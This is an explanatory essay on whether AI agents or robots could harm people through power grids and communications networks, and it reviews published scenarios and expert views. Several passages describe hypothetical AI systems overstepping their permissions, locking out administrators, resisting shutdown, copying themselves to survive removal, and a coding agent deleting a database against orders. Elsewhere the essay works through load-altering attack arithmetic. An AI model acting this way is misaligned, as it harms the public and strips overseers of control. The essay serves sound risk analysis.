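# Could Robots Turn Against Humans Through Power Grids and Communications Networks?

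## What the question means, and how grids and networks work

An electricity grid is the system of power plants, lines and substations that supplies a region with power. A communications network carries the region's calls, messages and data. Water pumps, card payments, hospitals and petrol stations all need at least one of the two, usually both. Computers control both systems, which raises the worry that a machine could cut off a region's electricity or telephones. This could in principle hurt millions of people, far more than a robot could hurt by attacking those within its reach.

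The phrase "turn against humans" covers three different kinds of event. Malfunction is harm from a machine that does its assigned job wrongly, with no attacker involved, as when a robot lawnmower mistakes a family's broadband cable for grass and cuts it. Hijacking is harm from a machine that a person has taken over or misused, as when a former tenant who still has the smart thermostat's password turns off the heating in January. Unauthorised action is harm from an AI agent doing something nobody told or allowed it to do. For example, an agent asked to look for a cheaper phone contract might cancel the existing one and leave the household without a line.

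Only unauthorised action comes close to what films mean by a revolt of the machines, but its definition doesn't require hatred or awareness. The agent in the example took a step towards its task that the family would have forbidden. Whether the agent had permission decides most of the unclear cases. If a person orders an AI agent to attack a grid and it complies, that is hijacking, however little help the agent needed. If an agent has permission to set a value but sets the wrong one by mistake, that is malfunction.

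The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better testing of thermostats won't stop an intruder with a stolen password, and a strong password doesn't help when an agent's owner has given it the password. Evidence about one kind of case also doesn't carry over well to another. A blackout that began with a software bug shows how fragile a grid can be, but it is very weak evidence about whether an AI agent would ever try to cause one.

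### Robots with and without bodies

A robot is a machine with sensors, a computer and moving parts that acts on the physical world with some autonomy. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, and it may have no body. The word "robots" in the question has to cover both, because people mostly operate a grid through computers. An engineer in a control room can open a circuit breaker a hundred miles away by clicking on it. Technicians often log in to remote sites to diagnose faults, and a program with an engineer's or technician's log-in could send the same commands they do.

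A robot's body is of limited use in attacking a power grid. A humanoid robot with bolt cutters at a substation fence is about as dangerous as a person with the same tool, and it can be at only one fence at a time. Software can run in many copies and reach many sites within minutes, but without a body it can't stop a repair crew from driving to a substation and closing the breaker by hand.

### How a grid stays in balance

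Power plants generate electricity, and high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances. The high voltage reduces losses along the way, according to EPA, the US environmental agency. Substations then lower the voltage, and local distribution lines carry the electricity to homes. The United States has thousands of power plants and hundreds of thousands of miles of high-voltage lines, according to *Electricity in the US*, an overview by EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study of grid security, reports that the country now also has more than five million solar installations.

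A grid stores little energy compared with what it delivers, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second. The normal frequency is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Conventional generators on the same grid all spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency. They slow down when demand exceeds generation and speed up when generation exceeds demand, so the frequency falls or rises with them.

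Suppose a large power plant fails without warning. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, describe what happens next:

1. The remaining generators give up some of the energy in their own rotation, or inertia. A typical plant holds enough to supply its full output for between two and seven seconds. This buys time, though the generators slow down as they give it up.
2. Automatic controls at the power plants detect the falling frequency and open valves to let in more steam or water. No operator has to act. Denholm and colleagues liken this to cruise control in a car.
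3. Over the following seconds and minutes, grid operators call on reserves, meaning plants with capacity to spare, and bring the frequency back to 60 Hz.

If all this comes too late, the last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. It starts at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and at 59.3 Hz in Texas, both about one per cent below normal. Circuit breakers automatically disconnect a small block of customers first, then larger blocks if the frequency keeps falling. In an example from Denholm and colleagues, a grid that loses one of thirty equal plants reaches 59.5 Hz in about two seconds if nothing else responds.

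Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through electronics and don't provide traditional inertia. But they can respond much faster than a steam valve, so a grid with many of them also needs less inertia.

Protective relays guard grid equipment against damage. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency on a line or machine and trips a breaker, often within a fraction of a second, if the reading leaves the safe range. This protects a transformer or generator but also disconnects it when the grid is already under stress. The power it carried shifts to neighbouring components, which may then overload and trip in turn. A failure that spreads this way, with each lost component overloading or disconnecting others, is called a cascading failure. It can cause a blackout without an attack, and relays can spread it even when they work as designed.

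There are limits to how far a blackout can spread. The United States has three main grids, connected by small direct-current links that carry some energy but essentially no disturbance in frequency. Someone who wanted to black out the whole country by unbalancing generation and demand would have to bring down all three grids.

Restarting a dead grid is slow because most power plants need electricity to start. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft by the grid operator, describes Britain's procedure. A few plants, under special contracts, can start with no outside supply, and they have at most two hours from NESO's instruction to start up and energise part of the network. Each becomes the core of a "power island". Operators then reconnect customers block by block, with ten minutes between blocks under the arrangements that Britain is adopting.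 Other plants join, the islands grow, and operators link them together. By 31 December 2026, the British system must be able to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. Restoration can be faster. After the cascading failure of 28 April 2025, Spain had its system back by four the next morning, according to the trade site Power Peak Digest. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* traces that failure to technical causes.

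### How calls and data travel

A mobile call starts as a radio signal from the handset to a base station, the equipment on a nearby mast or rooftop. The base station sends it to the operator's core network over fibre-optic cable, or by microwave dish where there is no fibre. The core is a fairly small number of computer sites that check whether the caller has an account, track which mast each phone is near, and connect the call. Home broadband runs over fibre or copper to a local exchange instead of a mast, and then into a similar core.

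The operator's own equipment connects to the internet, which consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Their routers, the machines that forward data, exchange messages about which addresses each network can reach, and use these messages to decide where to send data next. This process, called routing, lets traffic flow around a cut cable. But if a company's routers send out a wrong message or withdraw a right one, the company can become unreachable over the internet even though all its hardware still works.

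These layers fail on very different scales. A failed mast affects a neighbourhood, and phones there may still connect to a nearby mast. A cut fibre can isolate a town that has no second route. A fault in the core can disconnect all of an operator's customers across a country at once, even when every mast is intact. The core and the routing system matter most when assessing what software could do to communications.

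Communications networks also need electricity. Masts commonly have backup batteries that last from minutes to several hours, depending on the country and the operator. Exchanges and core sites tend to have diesel generators as well, which run until the fuel runs out. Customers' connections have become more vulnerable in one respect, because old copper telephones drew their power from the exchange, while a fibre connection stops working when the customer's router loses power. NESO warns energy companies that after a national power outage both mobile phones and landlines "may only function for a short period".

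### The computers that run the equipment

Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office computers. The standard guide is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its current edition in 2023. The basic unit of OT is a loop in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a target, and an actuator such as a valve, motor or breaker makes the correction. A central-heating thermostat works the same way.

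Operators use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software to monitor and control equipment spread over many sites. A server in the control centre collects and displays readings from the sites at set intervals, for example every five seconds or every minute. Commands travel back over fibre, radio, telephone line or satellite. According to NIST, devices such as protective relays mostly have their own local programming and can act without instructions from the centre. An intruder who shuts down the SCADA server therefore leaves operators unable to monitor the sites, which is serious, but does not by itself cut off the power.

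Operational technology (OT) is harder to secure than office computers. Office computers receive email from strangers all day, but someone can restart one that misbehaves. A power plant's controller may have to run without a break, and its owner has to plan any outage days or weeks ahead. The equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and some of it lacks basic features such as encryption or password protection. Software updates need lengthy testing before installation, so known weaknesses stay open in the meantime.

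The usual defence is to separate the office network from the operational technology (OT) network. NIST advises companies to place a buffer zone between them so that no traffic passes directly, to use separate accounts on each side, and to consider gateways that let data out of the OT network but nothing in. OT was once largely isolated by default because it ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols. Then companies wanted production figures in the head office and remote access for their engineers, and they replaced the old equipment with ordinary computers and network technology. Companies now have to build and maintain the separation themselves. How well they do this varies, and it affects much of the danger from outside.

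### What depends on what

The grid and the communications network depend on each other. In a hypothetical example from NIST, the microwave links that carry a transmission company's SCADA traffic fail, so operators can no longer monitor or control their equipment. As a result, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance sets off a cascading failure, and the blackout disrupts gas production, refineries, water treatment and pipelines. In the other direction, a blackout drains the batteries in phone masts, and the crews who have to restart the grid lose phone service. This is why NESO asks companies whether they have automated processes and communication systems that can cope with so little time.

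Robots and AI agents also depend on power grids and communications networks. A mobile robot must recharge after some hours of work. Many robots also receive their instructions or maps over a wireless network, and some rely on an AI model in a distant data centre. An AI agent without a body runs in a data centre and acts through a network connection. Data centres have backup generators, but they are among the grid's largest customers. *AI for the Grid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes growth in their share of US electricity towards 10 per cent within this decade as a reasonable estimate.

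A machine that blacked out a region would soon disable most of the robots there. An agent running in a data centre elsewhere would survive, but it could lose its connection to the equipment it was attacking once the local network went down. This makes a robot uprising less plausible, but it doesn't protect against a malfunction or a human attacker who doesn't care what happens to the machines.

### Six conditions for a disaster

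Machines could do grave harm through the power grid or the phone network only if six conditions were met. They would need access, skill, a reason to act, coordination across many sites, and the ability to keep the disruption going despite repair crews, and the disruption would have to cause serious harm to people.

Access means a path to equipment that matters, whether through an office network poorly separated from it, an engineer's remote log-in, or permission from the operator. Operators still fairly rarely give AI permission, so in most control rooms an AI agent would have to break in. CSIS cites a survey by the International Energy Agency in which 23 per cent of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as demand forecasting, and operators preferred software that gives advice to software that makes decisions.

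An intruder who gains access to operational technology (OT) still has to know what a given command will do to a given piece of equipment. OT is full of proprietary protocols and custom software that even good office IT staff don't understand. Malfunction is an exception, because a faulty controller already has access and can cause damage without this knowledge.

Of the six conditions, the reason to act differs most between the three causes and is the hardest to judge from the outside. A malfunctioning machine needs no reason. In a hijacking, the reason is a person's, and war, money and spite are all familiar motives. In an unauthorised action, the reason has to come from the agent's own task or training, and it is far from obvious why an agent with a job to do would cut the power.

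A grid's size helps protect it because an attacker would have to coordinate many attacks. Operators keep enough reserves to carry on after losing a large plant, so a big blackout usually requires many losses at nearly the same time. The United States has around 3,000 electricity distribution companies, according to National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?*, and an attack that works against one may fail against another. Stockton argues that the spread of small solar plants and batteries increases the number of targets an attacker has to hit, but he acknowledges that thousands of small installations may share a single weakness. Electric cars and smart appliances raise a similar problem on the demand side, because someone who controlled enough of them could attempt a load-altering attack, which involves switching many electrical devices on or off at once to unbalance a grid.

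Persistence matters because people will repair what an attacker disrupts. NIST recommends that operators be able to run their systems manually, without automation, and a grid with undamaged equipment can be back within a day or so. To keep the power off for weeks, an attacker would have to keep undoing the repairs or destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace. Large transformers are the usual concern because a new one can take many months to arrive.

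How many people an outage kills depends on how long it lasts, how large an area it covers and the weather, much more than on what kind of machine caused it. An hour without power is a nuisance for most people, though it can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. The danger grows as hospital generators run low on fuel and water treatment stops, and it grows faster in extreme heat or cold, or when people can't call an ambulance.

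## The scenarios that have been written, and what experts make of them

Researchers, officials and journalists have described many ways machines could bring down a grid or a phone network, and most are versions of five pathways. Each pathway leads to harm only if every step works, so the step least likely to succeed is a better guide to the danger than the most frightening one.

### Five pathways

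In the most familiar pathway, an AI agent breaks into an electricity company's office network and crosses into the operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It works out what the equipment does and sends harmful commands to many sites before anyone disconnects it. The least plausible step is turning access into a large physical effect, because companies use different equipment and grids hold reserves, so the agent would have to succeed in many places at once. The attack counts as hijacking if a person ordered it and as unauthorised action if no one did.

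An AI system doesn't need to break in if an operator has already put it in charge. Suppose a company gives the system authority over power plants or customers' supply, along with a target that only roughly matches what the company wants. The system cuts customers off because doing so improves its score, and staff fail to stop it. The staff's failure is the least plausible step, because they would hear about a blackout within minutes and could send crews to work the breakers by hand. It is more plausible if the company has dismissed those crews. However bad the result, this is a malfunction as long as the system stays within its permissions. It becomes unauthorised action when the system starts locking staff out.

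The third pathway uses devices in people's homes. Car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries often take commands from their manufacturer's servers. Whoever controls those servers could use the devices for a load-altering attack, changing electricity demand too much and too suddenly for the grid's reserves to compensate. A faulty software update might do the same without an attacker. This pathway's weak point is that enough of the devices have to be on the same grid, connected, and able to change their demand at that moment.

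Communications could fail if self-spreading software got into a phone company's core network, disabled it, and reinfected the machines as engineers restored them. Spreading is the easiest of these steps. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage, though each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt. But disabling office computers does not stop phones from working. The software would also have to reach the specialised computers that connect calls and stay on them while engineers rebuild them, which is the weakest part of the scenario.

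Finally, robots or drones could attack on site. They would have to reach substations or masts and damage equipment that is slow to replace, in enough places to overwhelm repair crews. The weakest step in this scenario is keeping the machines supplied. Dubber and Lazar note that an autonomous weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and they compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident. People could keep a whole fleet supplied, but that would make them the attackers.

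### The energy scenario and its price

Few authors have described any of this in enough detail to check. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system and harm follows. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for a cost estimate. Two of those concern critical infrastructure, and both come from *Not Just Superintelligence* (2025) by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux.

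One of these is the fullest published version of the pathway in which an AI system already has authority over a grid. In it, US utilities give increasing control to AI systems that are pursuing the wrong target, and the systems start balancing the grid with blackouts, which become longer and more frequent. Worried customers buy batteries, which increases demand, and the systems respond by taking control of power plants and slowing battery production. By 2028 some of them block human intervention entirely. They single out military bases as inefficient users, and China, which blames the United States for releasing the AI, threatens to intervene. Governments eventually remove AI from critical infrastructure, but public services get worse and unrest grows.

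Kalra and Boudreaux's account of the damage doesn't give the size of the electricity shortage, so Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of demand in the European Union and the United States would go unmet for three months. They multiplied the missing electricity by an estimate of what each undelivered megawatt-hour costs society.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of demand unmet for three months | 5% | 15% |
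| Electricity not delivered | 82 TWh | 246 TWh |
| Cost per undelivered MWh | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total cost | $0.82 trillion | $3.69 trillion |

The midpoint is $2.26 trillion. (The appendix prints the low estimate as $0.82 billion, but 82 million times $10,000 is $0.82 trillion.) If utilities shared the shortage evenly, every customer would lose power for between 70 minutes and three and a half hours a day. That would be severe rationing, which some countries have lived with, but it is far short of total grid failure.

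The cost per megawatt-hour comes from research on outages of 8 to 16 hours. Brief power cuts that people can plan around would probably cost less per megawatt-hour, while an unbroken outage that stopped hospitals and water treatment could cost much more. The figure is therefore a reasonable rough estimate of the economic damage a long shortage would do to two rich countries, whatever caused it. It does not measure how likely the shortage is, and Stix and colleagues explicitly decline to give likelihoods.

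The scenario is weakest where the systems "block human intervention". A lockout from the computers could last months only if many utilities, in several countries at once, had lost the ability to run their grids by hand. A utility might slowly let that ability lapse to save money, but that would be a different and longer scenario than Kalra and Boudreaux's, and somebody could notice during the years it took.

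Their other infrastructure scenario is about a security program instead of a grid controller. By 2027, companies and agencies across the economy rely on an AI system to defend their networks. In 2028, it starts to pursue perfect security. It treats slow humans as a risk, locks out administrators and interprets attempts to shut it down as attacks. Work at hospitals and ports slows drastically, and the system is hard to remove because copies remain in backups and in firmware, the software built into devices. Stix and colleagues put the cost at between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. They based the lower figure on Hurricane Sandy and the upper on Hurricane Maria, imagining that each storm had hit the whole United States as hard as it hit the places in its path.

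This calculation is much shakier. Hurricane Maria did damage worth 87 per cent of Puerto Rico's annual output, but it wrecked houses and power lines, which a misbehaving security program would leave intact. The scenario still deserves attention because security software needs the authority to block people and shut off connections, so it could do harm without having to break in.

More generally, Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems ever more access and authority, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a single trigger could cause a disaster. The trigger might be a system with goals its makers didn't intend, or a plain malfunction. Malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the problem of goals. They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. That may be right, but they don't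 say when to expect it. Their practical advice, which is easier to assess, is to give an AI system only the permissions its task requires. This would stop the energy scenario at its first step, because the system could recommend cutting off a town but couldn't do it.

### Weapons that outlast their orders

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, had complained about vagueness five months before the Playbook came out. In their view, AI safety researchers show that a catastrophe is conceivable but don't explain how an AI with the wrong goals would cause it. Ethicists who study military AI are more concrete, they say, but have concentrated on "killer robots", which soon run out of fuel. They argue that both groups have overlooked software weapons.

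Their own candidate is the military AI cyber agent, or MAICA, a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. It doesn't have to be more intelligent than people. States have two reasons to build one and aim it at electricity, fuel and water. They could coerce a government by threatening its population's basic services. And a small country without nuclear weapons might want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the country's leadership or cuts it off from the internet. Since each state fears that a rival will build one first, states may deploy the agents before testing them properly.

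The argument then depends on the agent copying itself. Someone can stop an agent on one computer by switching the computer off, but an agent that has spread copies or fragments of itself across many networks can lose some of them and rebuild from the rest. Dubber and Lazar think that removing it completely could mean re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications. They admit that a large AI model split across distant computers would run slowly and depend on unreliable connections, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

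They reply to three objections:

- Autonomous systems are brittle and would fail without supervision. They answer that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in standard formats with labels attached. If programs as simple as NotPetya could spread worldwide, a program that reads responses and changes its approach should do better.
- A large AI model would be easy to spot as it copied itself. They answer that companies have repeatedly failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes, and that an agent could put full copies only where there was room to hide them.
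- States could ban such weapons. They answer that software is cheap, easy to deny and almost impossible to inspect, since a state that reveals its methods makes them useless.

The reply on brittleness is more convincing for offices than for power stations, because operational technology is far less standardised. NotPetya could spread widely without any knowledge of transformers, but causing a chosen physical effect takes different skills. The paper's example is an attack on a country's election records, so it leaves out the steps that make a grid difficult to attack. Its account of how control is lost is also brief. A deployment goes wrong, or the agent escapes during development, and the agent then keeps attacking. The paper describes the means more concretely than most, but its account of the motive has some of the vagueness that Dubber and Lazar object to in others.

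In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. They considered the final stage of an attack, when the agent must decide for itself what to do with its access, the weakest. AI systems have improved at hacking since then. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber cites a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks. These tasks involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. But Dubber and Lazar had already warned that such exercises are too tidy to represent real networks. The score is much stronger evidence of progress on the earlier stages of an attack than on the last.

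Faulhaber also offers a scenario set in 2030, in which power fails across the United States, along with banks, flights, traffic lights and phone lines. Hospital ventilators will soon stop. The government suspects an unidentified attacker with an unknown purpose. The scenario is useful for testing response plans, but it is weak evidence that such an attack could happen. It begins after the attack has worked and doesn't explain how someone disrupts three separate grids with more than 7,000 power plants between them.

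### Would the machines cut off their own power?

A common objection to these scenarios is that the attack would defeat itself, because the machine would be destroying the grid or network it relies on.

Backup power would be a weak safeguard for an AI agent that shut down the grid. A data centre's generators need fuel, and in a long blackout people have to deliver it by road from depots whose pumps also need electricity. The agent might keep running for days, but it would then depend on the cooperation of the people whose power it had cut off.

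Selective disruption is a better reply. An agent running in Ireland would keep running if the power failed in Texas, and copies on several continents would make it safer still. Even on a single grid, a system that controlled individual substations could cut off some customers and keep others, as the AI systems do in the energy scenario, where they need the grid and never try to destroy it. Communications are harder to disrupt selectively, because an agent that cuts its own path to the equipment can't respond to what the engineers do next.

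The third reply is that the objection applies only to a machine that tries to preserve itself. A worm like NotPetya does not plan ahead, and a "dead hand" system is designed to strike when everything is already lost. A malfunctioning controller told to reduce demand might well cut off its own data centre because it uses so much power.

Still, the objection has force against scenarios in which machines deliberately take over from people and stay in control. The machines would need power stations, repair crews and chip factories for years, and robots can't yet run those on their own. An AI agent with a long task to finish also has a practical reason to keep the electricity on, whether or not it values its own existence. But the objection doesn't rule out a single destructive act by a machine that has no plans beyond it.

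### Would the threat of retaliation restrain an AI agent?

States hold back from attacking each other's grids partly because they fear retaliation. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, makes this point in Axios' *The Big One*. He says hackers linked to the Chinese government have already got into critical American systems, but governments know that the United States would respond to an attack and might not limit its response to cyberattacks.

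An AI agent has no cities or soldiers to lose. The threat of being switched off could in principle deter it, since an agent that no longer runs can't complete its task. But that threat could just as easily lead it to hide its actions or copy itself as to behave. Threats also can't prevent harm from a malfunction, because that harm isn't deliberate.

The threat of retaliation can still restrain the people around the agent. A government that expects to be blamed for whatever its software does has good reason to limit what the software can reach. This protection can fail in two ways. First, the agent may exceed its orders. Nakasone raises this possibility, warning that a state that has broken into systems critical to food and water could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. Second, a "dead hand" strikes only after its owner has lost everything that retaliation could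 threaten.

Threats of retaliation that work well on governments could also make an AI agent's mistake far more harmful. If an agent blacks out a city against its owner's wishes, the victims will think a foreign power attacked them. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries about leaders relying on AI to tell them who is attacking while AI is also carrying out the attacks. The experts in the Axios article tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

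### What officials and security experts expect

For that article, published in February 2026, Axios asked seven people, all either former senior officials or prominent security specialists, to describe how a big cyberattack using AI might unfold and to name their greatest worry. Several named electricity and water. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that attackers would disable backup systems too, so that the power couldn't come back quickly. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, also listed communications, healthcare and transport, but he expected an attack on one industry or a few targets, because it makes no sense to use the best weapons on everything at once.

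Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was the most certain that an attack of unprecedented scale is coming, but said of the timing, "Maybe one year, five years? We just don't know." He suggested Russia as a possible culprit. Jen Easterly, former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, was more measured. She said AI mostly scales up existing weaknesses, including too much trust in automation.

All seven are well informed, and most have seen secret intelligence. But they are all Americans who made their careers in security and defence, and they were invited to imagine the worst. Almost everything they describe is hijacking. Only Nakasone's lost agent comes close to a machine acting without permission, and a government had put it inside the system first.

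*Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* (2026), an account in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that Axios consulted more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity in November 2026, from AI enthusiasts to harsh critics. They expected constant and very disruptive attacks on companies and infrastructure over the next 18 months. In their good scenario, people regularly lose access to their bank, or flights stop for a day.

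On power cuts, however, the experts canvassed didn't consider a large catastrophe inevitable, according to Inc. Russia, a business publication. They thought an attack able to black out a whole region would probably need a state behind it, and that the thousands of separate US electricity companies would tend to keep the damage regional. Faulhaber, by contrast, thinks AI may enable terrorist groups and even individuals to carry out large attacks. Bill Gates similarly says that AI lets people with limited skills mount attacks, and he names electricity grids among the likely targets in an interview with *The Economist*, reported in Fakti.bg's *Bill Gates*.

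The November group had several outages from the preceding two weeks to consider. Microsoft had suffered a worldwide failure, the US aviation authority had halted flights, and Chase customers had had trouble with their bank. Inc. Russia reports that most of these problems apparently came from companies and agencies trying to protect their systems against future attacks, not from hackers. If that is right, precautions against AI attacks had caused more visible disruption that month than the attacks themselves. The outages would also resemble, in a milder form, the scenario in which a security program paralyses the systems it defends.

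Experts who talk about "losing control" of AI may not mean the same thing. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by specialists from many countries, uses the phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it is enough that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. That counts as a loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's. The same would be true of a one-day blackout that an AI agent caused and engineers repaired.

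### The case that cyberattacks fade quickly

Some scholars have long doubted that cyberattacks can do what others predict. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) set out this case in *The End of the Gray Zone?* before arguing against it. The effects of past attacks were often temporary and reversible, and very hard to time. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it tried to cripple communications and energy with cyberattacks, but the attacks were limited in scale and Ukraine recovered quickly. Where such attacks did help an army, it was already much stronger than its opponent and won by other means.

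One reason for this record is what the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls a "subversive trilemma", in which an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. A fast attack leaves little time to study the target, so it will probably be weak or unpredictable. Another reason is that cyber weapons don't stay effective. An ordinary software update can disable one even if nobody knew it was there, and an attacker who reveals one to frighten an enemy also reveals what the enemy needs to repair.

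Bahrami and colleagues believe that AI is removing these limits. In their view, the limits were always human, set by how fast analysts can study targets and how many operations a team can run. If software does that work, an attacker can strike again before the victim has recovered. They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Once attacks come faster than the victim can recover, a series of reversible outages becomes effectively permanent.

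This is the right comparison, and it corresponds to the condition of persistence. But AI is certain to speed up only the attackers, though defenders can use it too. And even a faster attacker has nothing to attack if operators disconnect their computers and run the grid by hand. Bahrami works for Dreadnode, which builds AI for offensive security, and Chang works for Cisco, which sells defences. Both companies benefit if people believe them, though that doesn't make them wrong.

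The sceptical case also has a gap when the danger is a machine acting without permission. Much of it concerns what generals need, such as an effect that starts on the right day and stops when they want it to. A runaway agent or a malfunctioning controller has no such requirements, and the trilemma is less of an obstacle to a machine that gives up control. The point about repair still holds. The people who restored Ukraine's networks didn't need to know the attacker's motives, and an outage caused by an AI agent would be no harder to fix merely because nobody had ordered it.

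### Putting a number on it

In a November 2026 assessment, the large hedge fund Bridgewater Associates wrote that it manages money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an attack that destabilises the economy within the next year. Axios reported the figure, and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος and Inc. Russia took it from Axios.

The event is a cyberattack that seriously affects the economy, carried out by anyone with any tools. An attack on banks would count, even without a blackout. The forecast is not that an AI agent will act on its own. In the Greek retelling the attack *will* destabilise the economy, while in the Russian one it is only *capable* of doing so, which is a much easier condition to meet.

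A hedge fund may also have good reasons to plan for a one-in-three risk that it privately considers smaller, since being unprepared would cost it so much. If the chance were one in three every year, such an attack would happen about once every two and a half years on average. No cyberattack has yet destabilised a large economy. Bridgewater could reply that AI has made the past a poor guide, which may be true, but its estimate would then be a judgement that past attacks can't support.

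Continuum Economics' *Cyberattacks and AI Misinformation*, an undated note from a consultancy, by contrast calls a major cyberattack a "tail risk" over the next 12 to 18 months, meaning an unlikely event with large consequences. The US Federal Reserve surveyed market participants in September and October 2026 for its report on financial stability, and 43 per cent named cyberattacks as a prominent risk, according to Portfolio's *Megkongatták a vészharangot a bankok* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. AI came first with 87 per cent, up from 50 per cent in May, but the respondents' worries about AI included opaque financing and a fall in share prices as well as hacking. These percentages show how many respondents were worried and can't be converted into a probability that what they fear will happen.

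Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why better numbers are so hard to find. An insurer's simplest model of catastrophe adds up the losses from every event in a given period:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events up to time t, each Z is the loss from one event, and X(t) is the total loss. For house fires, an insurer can estimate both the number of events and the losses from past claims. For advanced AI, there are hardly any past claims, and analysts can't list all the events that might happen. The Playbook's $2.26 trillion is a value of Z for one imagined event, with no estimate of N. Bridgewater's one in three is roughly a frequency, with no stated loss.

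Their remedy is to have one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters price them, repeatedly. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner in Atlanta, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues argue that such detail can reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, because the writer has to explain how each step happens and the underwriter has specific claims to question. For the energy scenario, an underwriter would want to know how many utilities use the same AI system, whether it can disconnect customers without approval, and how many hours a crew needs to remove it from the grid.

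## Calculations and simulations of how large a blackout could be

Simple arithmetic helps show how much generation a grid must lose, or how much demand it must gain, before it fails. Simulations give a fuller answer, but their results differ on how easily a grid collapses.

### How fast the frequency moves

When generation and demand suddenly come apart, the frequency starts to change at this rate:

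f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

- f₀ is the grid's normal frequency, 50 or 60 Hz.
- ΔP is the imbalance, meaning the gap between generation and demand, in gigawatts (GW).
- S is the combined capacity of the generators spinning on the grid, also in gigawatts.
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds. It is the time for which the generators could supply their full output from the energy of their own rotation.

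The rotating generators together store energy equal to H × S. The energy of a spinning object is proportional to the square of its speed, so a generator that slows by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its energy, which is why the formula contains a 2.

If 3 GW of extra demand appeared at once on a 50 GW system running at 50 Hz with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would start to fall at 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 50), or 0.375 Hz a second. If nothing responded, it would be 1 per cent below normal, roughly where American grids begin load shedding, after 1.3 seconds, and would pass 47.5 Hz in under seven seconds. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) cites European guidelines according to which a blackout can hardly be avoided below 47.5 Hz. Halving the inertia would double the speed of the fall.

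The formula describes only the first moment, because power plants' automatic controls soon start to act. It also assumes that all 3 GW of demand is added at once. If the same demand built up over a minute, reserves would have time to increase their output to match it.

Three gigawatts is a lot of household equipment. The power ratings below are typical round numbers.

| Device | Power of each | Number needed for 3 GW |
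|---|---|---|
| Public fast charger for cars | 150 kW | 20,000 |
| Car on a home charger | 7 kW | about 430,000 |
| Home solar installation in full sun, switched off | 5 kW | 600,000 |
| Humanoid robot, charging | 1 kW | 3 million |
| Robot vacuum cleaner, charging | 30 W | 100 million |

The main risk comes from the cars, and the robots add little to it because no country has close to three million humanoids. But an attacker could add demand only with cars that were plugged in and not yet charging. If that were one car in ten, the attacker would need to control 4.3 million cars.

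Reserves and load shedding determine how far the frequency falls. Texas always carries at least 2.7 GW of reserves, enough to withstand the loss of two nuclear units at once, according to *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019). That reserve would cover nine-tenths of the imbalance in the example, but steam plants need several seconds to respond, so load shedding would probably start first unless batteries responded sooner. With the Texan settings, the first step of load shedding would cut off 5 per cent of demand, or 2.5 GW, and leave a shortage of 0.5 GW that the reserves could easily make up. About one customer in twenty would lose power.

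### Two simulations of the same attack

Soltan and colleagues simulated attacks in which someone who already controls many high-wattage appliances in one region uses them to change electricity demand. They used two kinds of model because they knew of no large public model suitable for studying grid frequency.

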